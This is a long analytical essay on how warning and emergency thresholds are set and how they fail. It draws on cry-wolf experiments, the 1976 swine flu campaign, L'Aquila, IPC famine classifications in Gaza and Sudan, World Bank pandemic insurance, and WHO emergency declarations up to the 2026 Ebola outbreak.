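An experiment can remove these differences by randomly assigning people to more or less accurate warnings. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had 354 psychology students play the manager of a road maintenance company. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so the students should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

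Most of the students received advice from a computer aid, which recommended salting when the probability of freezing reached a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of these groups also saw the probability itself. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports the results below for each threshold over 60 nights, 18 of them freezing. The last two columns give the average expected cost per night of the students' decisions, so lower is better.

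| Aid's threshold | False alarm ratio | Freezes without a warning | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

The students followed the advice less closely at the 10% threshold than at 20% or 30%, which is a cry-wolf effect. At 40% they said they trusted the forecasts slightly more, but they again followed the advice less, after seeing it miss 11 freezes. Students who saw no advice had an average cost of $1,084, so the advice with the most false alarms saved no money for those who received it without a probability.

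Showing the probability saved about $50 a night on average, compared with about $44 for the best change of threshold. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn described the cry-wolf effect as moderate and false alarms as perhaps "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings. Their false alarm ratios ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if nearly every alarm were false.

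Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, tested a wider range on 2,000 British residents. In each of ten rounds, participants had 500 points, worth £5, and said how much they would pay for protection against an extreme season. For the first nine rounds, one group saw accurate forecasts, another saw too many warnings and a third saw too few. In the tenth round, all groups saw accurate forecasts. When warned in that round, the group that had seen too many warnings offered 305 points on average, compared with 330 in the accurate group. The false alarm ratio had been about 58% for the first group and 25% for the second, so more than doubling the ratio reduced the offer by about 8%.

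The group that had seen too few warnings offered more for protection in the last round, whether or not it received a warning. Missed warnings had taught these participants not to rely on the absence of a warning. In all groups, the stated probability influenced offers far more than the history of errors did. In *Weathering Climate Change*, Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025) observed similar learning in an experiment with farmers, who revised their beliefs about a forecast's accuracy after false alarms.

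These figures allow a rough estimate of what lost trust adds to the cost of a false alarm. The group with many false alarms had experienced about three more of them than the accurate group, so each reduced the response by roughly 2.5%. In the worked example from the previous section, a response costs $2 billion and prevents $100 billion of harm. If each false alarm made the next real response 2.5% less effective, it would cost an additional $2.5 billion. With T for this cost, C for the response and B for the harm prevented, the authority should act when

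p > (C + T)/(B + T)

which is 4.5/102.5, or about 4.4%, instead of 2%. That is a large change to the threshold, but an alarm with a 15% chance of being real would still justify acting. Nobody knows whether a government's response fades as a player's offer does, so the figure is only useful for testing how sensitive a criterion is to loss of trust.

### The 1976 swine flu campaign

In early 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. David Lewis, a 19-year-old private, died on 4 February. Laboratories identified a swine influenza virus in samples from Lewis and several other soldiers, and blood tests later suggested that it had infected about 230 people on the base. Scientists thought the virus was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people.

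David Sencer, who directed the US Centers for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country before the next winter. In his memo, he described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu but gave no probability. President Gerald Ford announced the campaign on 24 March and asked Congress for $135 million. By summer nobody had found the virus spreading outside Fort Dix, yet the campaign continued. When insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, Congress made the federal government liable for injuries instead.

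Vaccination began on 1 October. Within two weeks, three elderly people died after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and several states suspended their programmes, although investigators found no sign that the vaccine had caused the deaths. The more serious problem was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. The vaccine caused about one additional case per 100,000 people vaccinated. Officials stopped the campaign on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and Sencer lost his job a few weeks after the campaign ended.

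Officials had good reason in March to prepare for a pandemic, because vaccine takes months to make and a repeat of 1918 would have been catastrophic. They had less reason to commit at the same time to vaccinating everyone. Some advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. In their review for the next health secretary, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for joining the two decisions and for not setting points at which to reconsider. A lower tier that funded manufacture, with a separate criterion for starting injections, would have kept most of the protection and avoided most of the harm.

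It is hard to prove that the 1976 episode caused later distrust of vaccines, though people often blame it. About 80 million Americans accepted a new vaccine during the 2009 influenza pandemic, so the memory of 1976 did not prevent a large campaign. More people might have accepted the vaccine without that memory.

### L'Aquila

By March 2009, small earthquakes had shaken the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who measured radon gas, alarmed residents by predicting larger ones, and the authorities ordered him to stop. On 31 March the civil protection department brought members of its national risk commission to the city for a meeting of about an hour. The department's head, Guido Bertolaso, had said in a recorded telephone call that the meeting was a media operation to calm the public.

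The scientists at the meeting considered a major earthquake unlikely but did not rule it out. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, however, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told the public that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He also agreed when the interviewer suggested that people relax with a glass of wine. The claim about energy was wrong because small tremors release only a tiny fraction of the energy of a large earthquake and slightly raise the chance that one will follow.

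At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Two tremors had come in the hours before. Many families in the area traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor, but relatives testified that the official reassurance had persuaded people to stay in bed. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, kept his family at home and lost his wife and daughter.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge held that they had assessed the risk superficially and given false reassurance, and he linked this to 29 of the deaths. Newspapers around the world wrongly reported that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeals court acquitted the six experts in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, which he did not have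 to serve in prison. Italy's supreme court upheld both decisions a year later.

In L'Aquila, false reassurance did harm within a week because it led people to give up a precaution they already took, sleeping outdoors. Officials were so anxious to suppress one man's false alarm that they made this worse error. Evacuating the city might well have failed the cost-loss test, since such tremors so rarely precede a disaster. But sleeping outdoors was little trouble for a family, and an honest statement that the risk was small but increased would have left that choice open.

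### From local warnings to global declarations

The cry-wolf effect has been measured in people who receive many warnings and soon learn whether each was right. A global body may declare an emergency only once every few years. Its main audience is governments, which have experts who can read the evidence, and it may never become clear whether a declaration was unnecessary or prevented a disaster. The gradual loss of attention found in experiments should therefore matter less for global declarations.

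A single conspicuous failure may weaken later warnings more than routine false alarms do. People forget a false tornado warning that sent them to a cellar for ten minutes, but the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign injured healthy people, and the official who recommended it lost his job. Officials who watched that happen have reason to hesitate the next time, whatever the public thinks. The dispute over WHO's handling of influenza in 2009 also involved accusations about motives, which tornado studies do not measure. An auditor should treat the local findings as evidence that false alarms can do lasting harm, but should not apply their percentages to a global body without testing a wide range of values.

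### Practices with evidence behind them

Stating the probability has the best support. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, it improved decisions at every threshold. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* similarly recommends presenting alerts as signs of elevated risk, because people lose confidence fastest when they read alerts as yes-or-no predictions. A body that makes a yes-or-no declaration can still publish the probability estimate behind it.

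There is also experimental evidence against raising a threshold just to look more reliable. The students' trust was highest at the 40% threshold, but their decisions were no better than at 30%, because the aid missed most of the freezes.

Explaining an alarm afterwards is sensible and takes little effort, but the evidence for it is weaker. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends transparency to reduce scepticism, and LeClerc cites research on in-car alarms that found people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause. Neither source tests an explanation from an international body. The tornado interviews give a reason to try explaining, since many people assumed that a false alarm was a warning issued without good cause.

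Planning before an emergency may do more to get people to act than reducing false alarms. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, households without an emergency plan had less than half the odds of taking protective action that households with one had. A rise of nearly 40 percentage points in the false alarm ratio was associated with an equally large drop. Households that make plans are probably more careful anyway, so the plan itself can't explain the whole difference.

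## Writing numerical criteria: famine and pandemic insurance

The UN-backed IPC scale, which runs from minimal hunger (Phase 1) to famine (Phase 5), defines famine numerically. The World Bank sold insurance that paid out automatically once an epidemic met a list of numerical conditions. Both systems depended on counting deaths, which come late in a crisis and often go unrecorded.

### The famine test

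An area is in famine when it passes three thresholds at once. An IPC fact sheet (2024) gives the main figures, and the IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025) adds the threshold for arm measurements.

| Measure | Famine threshold |
|---|---|
| Households with an extreme lack of food | 20% |
| Young children with acute malnutrition | 30% by weight for height, or 15% by arm circumference |
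| Deaths from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease | 2 per 10,000 people a day, or 4 per 10,000 children under five |

Weight for height compares a child's weight with that of healthy children of the same height. Measuring arm circumference takes only a tape around the upper arm, and a reading below 125 millimetres counts as acute malnutrition. The two measures identify different children as malnourished, so they have different thresholds. The IPC (2020) prefers weight for height and allows arm circumference only when reliable weight-for-height data are missing.

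If analysts have clear evidence that an area has passed the thresholds on all three measures, they classify it as "famine with solid evidence". If they have clear evidence for two, and the wider evidence suggests that the area has probably passed the third, they classify it as "famine with reasonable evidence". The labels differ in certainty but denote equally severe hunger, as the American early-warning network FEWS NET points out. In 2019 the IPC introduced "famine likely", a forerunner of the weaker label. According to *New guidelines to enhance food insecurity and malnutrition analysis*, the IPC had struggled to reach conclusions about Somalia in 2011 and South Sudan in 2017 because little evidence was available on the ground.

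The Famine Review Committee is a small group of independent specialists in food security, nutrition and mortality. National analysts trigger a review when they conclude that an area is in famine or cannot agree whether it is. The IPC's central office or one of its partner organisations can also request one. The Committee then decides whether the finding is plausible. Governments and aid agencies, rather than the Committee or the IPC, formally declare a famine, but news reports such as Axios' *Famine in Gaza confirmed by hunger monitor for first time* (2025) treat the classification itself as the announcement.

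The first two thresholds are shares of an area's population, so a very large number of starving people may not count as a famine. In 2021, analysts placed 353,000 people in Tigray, northern Ethiopia, in Phase 5 (World Peace Foundation, 2025), but the Committee found only a risk of famine there.

### Gaza in August 2025

Analysts studying the Gaza Strip finished work on 4 August 2025 without agreeing how to classify its two northern governorates. The Committee took up the case that day and published its findings on 22 August.

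In Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, 36% of the 504 households in a telephone survey reported very severe hunger in July. After weighing this against other evidence, the analysts put 30% of households in the worst category, above the 20% threshold. Nobody had been able to conduct a representative survey of children, so the Committee used arm measurements from clinics, vaccination campaigns and feeding programmes. These showed a malnutrition rate above 15% that was doubling about every four weeks.

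No survey of deaths covered the previous six weeks. The health ministry was attributing about six deaths a day to malnutrition across the whole Strip, and the number was rising fast. The Committee argued that this count missed people who died at home and people who died of wounds or infections because they were malnourished. It inferred that Gaza Governorate had passed the threshold for deaths and classified the area as in famine with reasonable evidence.

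The finding on deaths came mainly from knowledge of how famines usually develop, rather than from the ministry's count. Roughly 945,000 people, about 45% of the Strip's 2.1 million, were in Gaza Governorate at the time. At the threshold of two deaths per 10,000 people a day, about 190 people would die there each day, more than 30 times the ministry's count for the entire Strip. The comparison is rough because the ministry counted only deaths it officially attributed to hunger, while the threshold also covers deaths from disease in malnourished people.

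Applied to the neighbouring governorates, the same test gave different results.

| Governorate | Households in the worst category | Child malnutrition by arm circumference | Deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza | 30% | Above 15% | Inferred to be above the threshold | Famine with reasonable evidence |
| Deir al-Balah | 25% | 9% | Judged below the threshold | Emergency (Phase 4) |
| Khan Younis | 20% | Below 15% | Judged below the threshold | Emergency (Phase 4) |
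| North Gaza | 40% | Too little evidence | Too little evidence | Not classified |

North Gaza had the largest share of starving households, and the Committee thought conditions there were as bad as those in Gaza Governorate or worse. But only 94 households answered the survey and there was too little evidence on malnutrition, so the area received no classification.

The review took 18 days, which is quick for a committee, but malnutrition in Gaza Governorate was growing fast enough to rise by more than half in that time.

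### The dispute over arm measurements

Critics accused the IPC of relaxing its famine criteria for Gaza. The Washington Free Beacon's *UN-Backed Famine Watchdog Quietly Changed Standards, Easing Way To Declare Famine* quoted Richard Goldberg, a former White House official, as saying that the data did not support a famine and that the United Nations was changing the rules to get the political outcome it wanted. Israel's government also objected to the use of a 15% threshold instead of 30%, and said that figures for all of July fell below even the lower threshold. It demanded that the IPC retract the report.

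The Committee replied that the IPC had accepted arm measurements for famine classification since 2019 and had used them in South Sudan in 2020 and Sudan in 2024. Its *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025) adds that the Committee had applied the 15% threshold in Gaza since March 2024. Four of its five reviews there did not put child malnutrition in the worst phase.

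To compare the two measures, the Committee used nine earlier surveys from the Middle East, in which the malnutrition rate by weight for height was typically 1.9 times the rate by arm circumference. Dividing 30% by 1.9 gives 15.8%, so the 15% threshold for arm circumference is about right but slightly lenient. None of the surveys came from wartime Gaza, and the Committee acknowledged that calculating the ratio differently would give somewhat different results.

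The figures for the whole of July conflict less with the Committee's figures than they seem to. The Committee asked for data in half-month periods because conditions were changing quickly. If malnutrition doubles over four weeks and ends at 20%, the average for the period is about 14%. A monthly average can therefore stay below a threshold that an area has recently passed.

The bias from which children get measured is harder to assess. Many screening programmes looked for new cases and left out children already in treatment, and many of the children they measured were receiving extra food. Both make malnutrition look rarer than it is. But parents may be more likely to bring in a visibly thin child, which would have the opposite effect. The Committee judged that the data probably underestimated malnutrition, but only a representative survey could have tested that.

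The IPC did not change its rule for Gaza, as critics have claimed. It had used the same 15% threshold elsewhere and in earlier Gaza reviews that found no famine. Critics have a stronger case that the IPC explained the rule unclearly. Its 2024 fact sheet mentions only the 30% threshold, so anyone relying on it would have thought that 15% was new. The Committee's report also calls 15% the standard famine threshold in one place, but explains in another that a rate above 15% does not by itself distinguish famine from the phase below. A body that allows a substitute measure should include it in the short public version of its criteria, along with any judgement needed to interpret it.

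### Deaths come last

People go hungry, then lose weight, and then die, often of infections that a well-fed person would survive. A test that requires all three can be met only in the last stage. In an area of one million people, the threshold for deaths is 200 a day. If a survey asks families about deaths over the previous three months, about 18,000 people will have died by the time it records a rate that high. The IPC accepts that "many people will have died by the time a famine is declared".

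The worst modern example is Somalia, where the UN did not declare famine until 20 July 2011, although FEWS NET and a UN food-monitoring unit had been warning of a crisis since late 2010. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that the crisis caused about 258,000 deaths between October 2010 and April 2012. Roughly half of those deaths occurred before the declaration.

The thresholds were only partly to blame, because donors had months of warnings and did too little. The armed group al-Shabaab obstructed aid to the areas it controlled, and American counter-terrorism law made aid agencies afraid to work there. But donors gave much more after the declaration. They treated the worst phase on the scale as the signal to begin, although it was meant to describe how bad things had become.

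In Somalia's next major drought, the IPC projected in 2022 that parts of the country would face famine. Donors sent far more aid than in early 2011, and no area met the famine thresholds, but researchers still estimated about 43,000 excess deaths that year. Counting the projection as a false alarm because no famine followed would ignore those deaths.

Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul amid delayed responses* describes a paper arguing that the threshold for deaths is also too high for cities and middle-income countries, though it suits rural Africa. In a young, urban population with good health care, few people normally die, so deaths can multiply many times over without reaching two per 10,000 people a day. A survey in Gaza covering October 2023 to January 2025 found about one death per 10,000 people a day from all causes, many times the pre-war rate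 but half the famine threshold. The paper proposes resetting the death threshold and using earlier signs such as falling birth weights. Both changes would make the test quicker, but analysts would need to know what is normal in each place, and war often destroys those records too.

### Sudan, and famines nobody can measure

Sudan's civil war, which began in April 2023, has repeatedly prevented analysts from completing the test. In July 2024 the Committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in North Darfur. Experts suspected famine in two nearby camps, Abu Shouk and Al Salam, but had too little data to confirm it or rule it out, according to the Food Security Portal. The IPC did not classify those camps as in famine until December. Sudan's government rejected the findings and suspended cooperation with the IPC.

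By September 2025, there was reasonable evidence of famine in the city of El Fasher and the besieged town of Kadugli. Conditions in Dilling, another besieged town, appeared similar to those in Kadugli, but a lack of data prevented classification (TRT World, 2025).

Even a very high malnutrition rate may not be enough for a famine classification. Surveys in December 2025 found acute malnutrition in 52.9% of children in Um Baru and about 34% in Kernoi, two areas that had taken in people fleeing El Fasher. The IPC issued an alert but stressed that it was not a formal famine classification (UN News, 2026). In October 2026, the IPC reported acute malnutrition rates of 38% and 30.8% in two camps in Eastern Jebel Marra, along with severe hunger and high death rates. The Committee still thought there was too little survey data for a full analysis, according to UN News.

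By late 2026 the IPC was warning of a growing risk of famine across much of western and southern Sudan. In its June analysis, it classified 135,000 people in Phase 5 and identified 14 areas at risk, including El Fasher and Kadugli, where it had found famine the year before (Pan-African News Wire's *19.5 Million Sudanese Face Acute Food Insecurity as Famine Risk Grows* (2026)). Somalia was also at risk again. A September notice listed by the Food Security Portal cited high hunger and malnutrition, which flooding was expected to worsen.

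More food entered Gaza after the October 2025 ceasefire. The IPC's December analysis no longer classified any area as in famine, though the Committee said the risk persisted. The Food Security Portal lists no IPC notice on Gaza between early August and mid-October 2026, so Gaza's status that autumn is unclear.

### Insurance without human judgement

The World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after money arrived too slowly in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. In 2017 it arranged $425 million of cover for three years, $320 million by selling bonds and $105 million through similar contracts. Investors earned high interest, and Japan and Germany paid most of it. If an epidemic met the published conditions, investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards the response in poor countries.

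The conditions for payment covered the number of deaths, the spread of the disease across borders and whether cases were still rising. For Ebola, the first payment from investors, $45 million, required at least 250 deaths, including at least 20 in a second country. The maximum payment, $150 million, required 2,500 deaths. An outside firm did the calculation from published figures, and nobody at the World Bank could speed up or block a payment.

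In August 2018 an Ebola outbreak began in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. It had killed more than 250 people by December and 2,287 by the time it ended in June 2020. The insurance paid nothing, because it required 20 deaths in a second country and only four people died in Uganda, the one other country the outbreak reached. Officials released about $61 million from the facility's smaller cash fund, which they could use at their discretion.

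The border condition was meant to make the insurance cheaper by making payouts rarer, and to reserve them for epidemics in several countries, which are more likely to need international money. But in this case, Uganda had prepared well and stopped the disease from spreading, which helped keep the number of deaths there too low for a payout. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the scheme would pay only when it was too late to contain an outbreak.

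The World Bank said that if the facility had existed during the West African Ebola epidemic, it could have released $100 million as early as July 2014, about three months before money on that scale arrived. But Ebola spread widely in three countries in that epidemic. A condition requiring spread across borders can therefore look harmless in a backtest on that epidemic but prevent a payout in an outbreak that stays mostly in one country.

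COVID-19 did trigger the insurance, but slowly. By the end of February 2020 the disease had killed thousands of people in China and more than 20 in Iran. But the rules did not allow a payment until 12 weeks after the outbreak began, which meant late March. In a first calculation in April, the growth condition was still unmet. On 17 April the outside firm confirmed that the outbreak met every condition, and the facility owed $195.84 million. By then, 11 weeks after WHO had declared a global emergency, about 150,000 people worldwide had died. The World Bank divided the money among 64 poor countries, an average of about $3 million each, and later dropped its plan for a second round of bonds.

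The facility had a lot of basis risk, which is the insurers' term for the gap between what a contract measures and the losses people suffer. Automatic payment avoided an argument over whether COVID-19 was serious enough, but it also meant that nobody could correct conditions that fitted badly. A discretionary fund, like the one that paid out for Ebola, allows such corrections.

### Early signs and projections

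A criterion based on deaths rarely produces a false alarm but inevitably comes late. Food prices, failed harvests and admissions to feeding clinics give earlier warning, though many bad harvests never lead to famine. Early measures are therefore best used to release money for food stocks and surveys, and death counts to establish afterwards how severe the crisis became.

The IPC already gives early warnings in two forms. A projection describes the most likely course of events, while a statement of famine risk describes a worse course that has a realistic chance of happening. Donors can act on either but are not obliged to.

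Projections are hard to check because they may prompt action that prevents what they predict. In March 2024 the Committee projected imminent famine in northern Gaza, but three months later it found only a risk of famine (World Peace Foundation, 2024). The Committee says that a projection should count as effective, not inaccurate, if the action it prompts prevents the worst. This is reasonable, but it could excuse any failed projection. A fairer check would also consider whether the assumptions published with the projection held. The August 2025 projection for Gaza assumed continued fighting, no ceasefire and only modestly better access for aid. If those assumptions hold and famine does not follow, the projection was wrong, but if more aid arrives than the analysts assumed, its accuracy is unknown.

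### Combining several thresholds

Requiring several measures to pass at once protects against a false alarm from any one of them, but it also causes missed warnings. If three measures each pass their thresholds in 90% of famines and 10% of lesser crises, and their errors are independent, all three will pass in about 73% of famines and 0.1% of lesser crises.

| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Hit rate if deaths cannot be measured in half of famines |
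|---|---|---|---|
| All three must pass | 73% | 0.1% | 36% |
| Any two must pass | 97% | 3% | 89% |
| Any one must pass | 99.9% | 27% | 99% |

Real measures of hunger, malnutrition and deaths rise together, so the differences between the rules would be smaller in practice. The last column still gives a good reason to accept "reasonable evidence", because analysts who had to measure deaths directly every time would miss many famines in the wars where famine is most likely. The IPC's rule is a little stricter than "any two", since analysts must also judge that the third threshold has probably been passed.

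A rule that requires every measure to reach its threshold can't be met until the slowest one does, as happened with the World Bank's pandemic insurance during COVID-19. Adding a condition to such a rule can only delay or prevent a declaration, so each condition should rule out a specific kind of false alarm that the others would not.

### When someone withholds the data

Besieging armies and hostile governments can keep surveyors out, which may prevent an area from being classified under a strict numerical test. In north-east Nigeria, experts recognised a famine in 2016 only in retrospect, according to the World Peace Foundation. A party that controls food supplies can also affect the measurements. The Committee describes a repeated cycle in Gaza in which supplies rose after an IPC warning, malnutrition eased slightly, and new restrictions followed a few months later. The Committee does not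 claim that anyone was managing the figures, but the cycle kept moving malnutrition away from the famine threshold without ending the crisis.

One remedy is to take the analysis away from a government that obstructs it. Under rules announced in November 2024, if there is interference or delay in a government-led analysis, IPC experts must take it over within two weeks of evidence pointing to famine, CNBC Africa reported. This prevents officials from suppressing a finding, but experts still cannot survey a town that nobody can enter.

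A body could instead presume that the threshold has been passed whenever someone refuses access. That would remove the reward for hiding a famine. But it would also produce false alarms when a government kept outsiders away for other reasons, and make the classification easier to dismiss.

A better option is to publish a separate category for areas with strong signs of famine that surveyors can't reach. The Committee said North Gaza was probably at least as badly off as Gaza Governorate, but on a map an unclassified area can look less urgent than a neighboring area classified as in famine. A separate category would avoid this if it had consequences fixed in advance, such as releasing emergency funds and publicly naming whoever refused access.

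## Writing criteria for expert judgement: the WHO's global health emergency

WHO's criteria for a global health emergency contain no numbers, so the Director-General can declare one before deaths have been fully counted. A siege that keeps surveyors out therefore can't prevent a declaration the way it can prevent a famine classification. The drawback is that decisions are hard to predict. Under the same definition and the same Director-General, WHO declared one Ebola emergency in the eastern Congo 50 weeks after the first notice and another after 12 days.

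### The definition

Article 1 of the International Health Regulations defines a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as an extraordinary event that poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and could require a coordinated international response. The amended text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines a public health risk as "a likelihood of an event that may affect adversely the health of human populations". The text sets no minimum likelihood or number of people or countries affected, and it does not define "extraordinary".

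Two parts of the definition exclude few events. Most serious infections could cross a border, and most large outbreaks in poor countries could require outside help. Decisions therefore tend to depend on whether an event is extraordinary, which is the part with the least guidance. When states amended the Regulations in 2024, they left this wording unchanged.

### Which events governments must report

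Annex 2 of the Regulations sets out which events governments must report to WHO. They must report even a single case of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For a longer list that includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, officials must always work through the four questions that determine whether they have to notify WHO. They must do the same for any other event of potential international concern, even if they don't know its cause.

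The annex gives prompts for each question. To judge seriousness, for example, officials consider whether there are many cases for that place and time, whether health workers are falling ill, and whether the country needs outside help. They have to decide for themselves how many cases are "many".

*Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, 2011) tested how consistently officials answer that question. National officials from about three-quarters of the countries invited assessed ten fictitious events, and an expert panel assessed the same events separately. For the events that the panel would have reported, typically 82% of the officials agreed. For the others, only about 51% agreed that no report was needed, which is a false alarm rate of nearly 50%. That is a reasonable balance for a notification. But reporting a fictitious event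 has no consequences, whereas a government reporting a real one may worry about its tourism and exports.

WHO can ask a government to verify press reports or information from other sources without waiting for the government to report first. The government must give a first reply within 24 hours. On 16 May 2026, the day before it declared the Ebola emergency, WHO was still following up with the Congo and Uganda about their formal notifications.

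### Who decides

Article 12 sets out how the Director-General declares a PHEIC. He forms a preliminary view and consults the affected government. If they agree the event is a PHEIC, he asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what WHO should recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee advises on whether the event is a PHEIC. The Director-General makes the final decision either way, so the government has no veto.

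Article 12 of the International Health Regulations requires the WHO Director-General to consider five things when deciding whether to declare a global emergency: information from the affected state, the questions in Annex 2, the Emergency Committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and an assessment of the risks to health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic. The article does not rank or weight them.

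The Director-General chooses the committee's members from a standing list of experts, and at least one should be the affected state's nominee. That state can present its views to the committee but can't postpone the meeting. Meetings are short. WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019) describes a four-hour teleconference that included a legal briefing, a check for conflicts of interest and presentations from three governments. WHO's *Third Meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025) reports that 14 of the 16 members of the mpox committee met for five hours in February 2025.

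The Regulations also create a Review Committee, which advises on how the rules work. It decides by majority, and members who disagree can include a written dissent in its report. An Emergency Committee only has to produce a brief summary of its deliberations. Outsiders may therefore learn less about disagreements over a global emergency than about those over the wording of the Regulations.

### The record before 2026

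By November 2026, WHO had convened Emergency Committees for 12 events since the Regulations took effect in 2007 and had declared nine of them PHEICs, according to Tribune Online's *Ebola* (2026). The other three were the respiratory disease MERS, yellow fever in Angola and the Congo in 2016, and a small Ebola outbreak in the western Congo in 2018.

| Event | First notice to WHO | Declaration | Interval | Cases reported by then |
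|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 21 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 20 weeks | 1,711 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 50 weeks | About 2,500 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days | About 7,800 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 11 weeks | More than 16,000 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 days | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected |
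| MERS | September 2012 | Never | n/a | More than 2,600 since 2012 |

The delays arose at different stages. In 2014 the Director-General, Margaret Chan, did not convene a committee until August, when Ebola had already killed more than 900 people. The committee then unanimously advised a declaration. Under the Regulations, the only test for convening a committee is whether the Director-General thinks a PHEIC may be under way, so an event can go unexamined for as long as the Director-General thinks otherwise. No committee ever considered Yemen's cholera epidemic, which began in 2016 and reached more than two million suspected cases.

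In 2018–19 the delay came from the committee. It declined to advise a declaration at about 200 Ebola cases, at about 1,200 and at more than 2,000. At the third of those meetings, in June 2019, the committee called the spread to Uganda "not unexpected" and praised Uganda's response, according to Global Times' *DR Congo Ebola outbreak not considered health emergency of int'l concern*. It considered the outbreak an emergency for the Congo and the region, but not the world. A month later the virus reached Goma, a Congolese city of well over a million people on the Rwandan border, and the committee advised a declaration. It therefore agreed when the main new development was inside the Congo, although it had refused just after the disease crossed a border.

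The committee split over whether to advise declaring an emergency for COVID-19 when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020. Some members thought it was too early to use an alert they considered restrictive and all-or-nothing. Confirmed cases rose from fewer than 600 then to about 7,800 a week later, when the committee met again and advised a declaration. Part of that increase came from wider testing, but early in an epidemic, cases can grow a lot during a week's delay.

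The mpox decision in July 2022 was the first in which a Director-General overrode his committee. Nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it. Opponents pointed out that few patients became severely ill and that most cases were among men who have sex with men, whom a declaration might stigmatise. Only five people had died by then, but Tedros declared the emergency because the virus was spreading quickly in ways that scientists did not yet understand.

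The MERS committee met ten times between 2013 and 2015 and never advised a declaration, mainly because the virus did not spread steadily in the community, although it caused large outbreaks in hospitals. In 2015 one traveller returning to South Korea started a chain of infections that led to 186 cases and 38 deaths. But South Korea stopped the outbreak, and MERS has not become a pandemic. The committee's decision can be considered correct if a PHEIC is meant to warn of possible pandemics, but it may be considered a missed warning if a PHEIC is meant to bring help for any dangerous international outbreak.

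### Ebola in 2026

The first known patient in the 2026 outbreak, a health worker in the Congo's Ituri province, fell ill on 24 April. On 5 May the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area, where four health workers had died within four days (WHO, 2026). Investigators reached the affected areas on 13 May. A local laboratory tested 20 samples with a standard Ebola test and found nothing, because the test can't detect the Bundibugyo species. The national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus on 15 May. The same day, Uganda confirmed that a man who had died in a Kampala hospital had been infected with it.

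The declaration came two days later, when the outbreak had been spreading for at least three weeks and probably longer. Anaïs Legand, a WHO specialist in dangerous viruses, thought it had started "a couple of months ago", according to Anderson (2026), in *WHO*. Samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa through a region at war, and health workers mistook the first symptoms for malaria or typhoid. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said WHO had been "a little late" to identify the outbreak. Tedros replied that WHO supports national surveillance but does not replace it. Going by these dates, most of the delay came before anyone could apply the criteria, and wording them more loosely would not have shortened it.

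The case for declaring an emergency rested more on signs of wider spread than on the small number of known cases. Eight of the first 13 samples tested in Kinshasa were positive, a share so large that officials were probably finding only a fraction of the cases. The two patients in Kampala had no apparent link to each other, which suggested that infected people were leaving the Congo by more than one route. WHO also cited the deaths of health workers, the fighting in Ituri and the lack of an approved vaccine or treatment.

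Tedros declared the emergency on 17 May without first hearing from a committee. allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures* reported WHO's defence that he had followed Article 12. Article 12 supports him in part. When the governments concerned agree, as both did here, it directs him to ask the committee about recommendations, not about whether the event is a PHEIC. But it also requires him to consider the committee's advice when he decides, and he had none. Critics could therefore call his decision irregular, though the text is loose enough to allow it.

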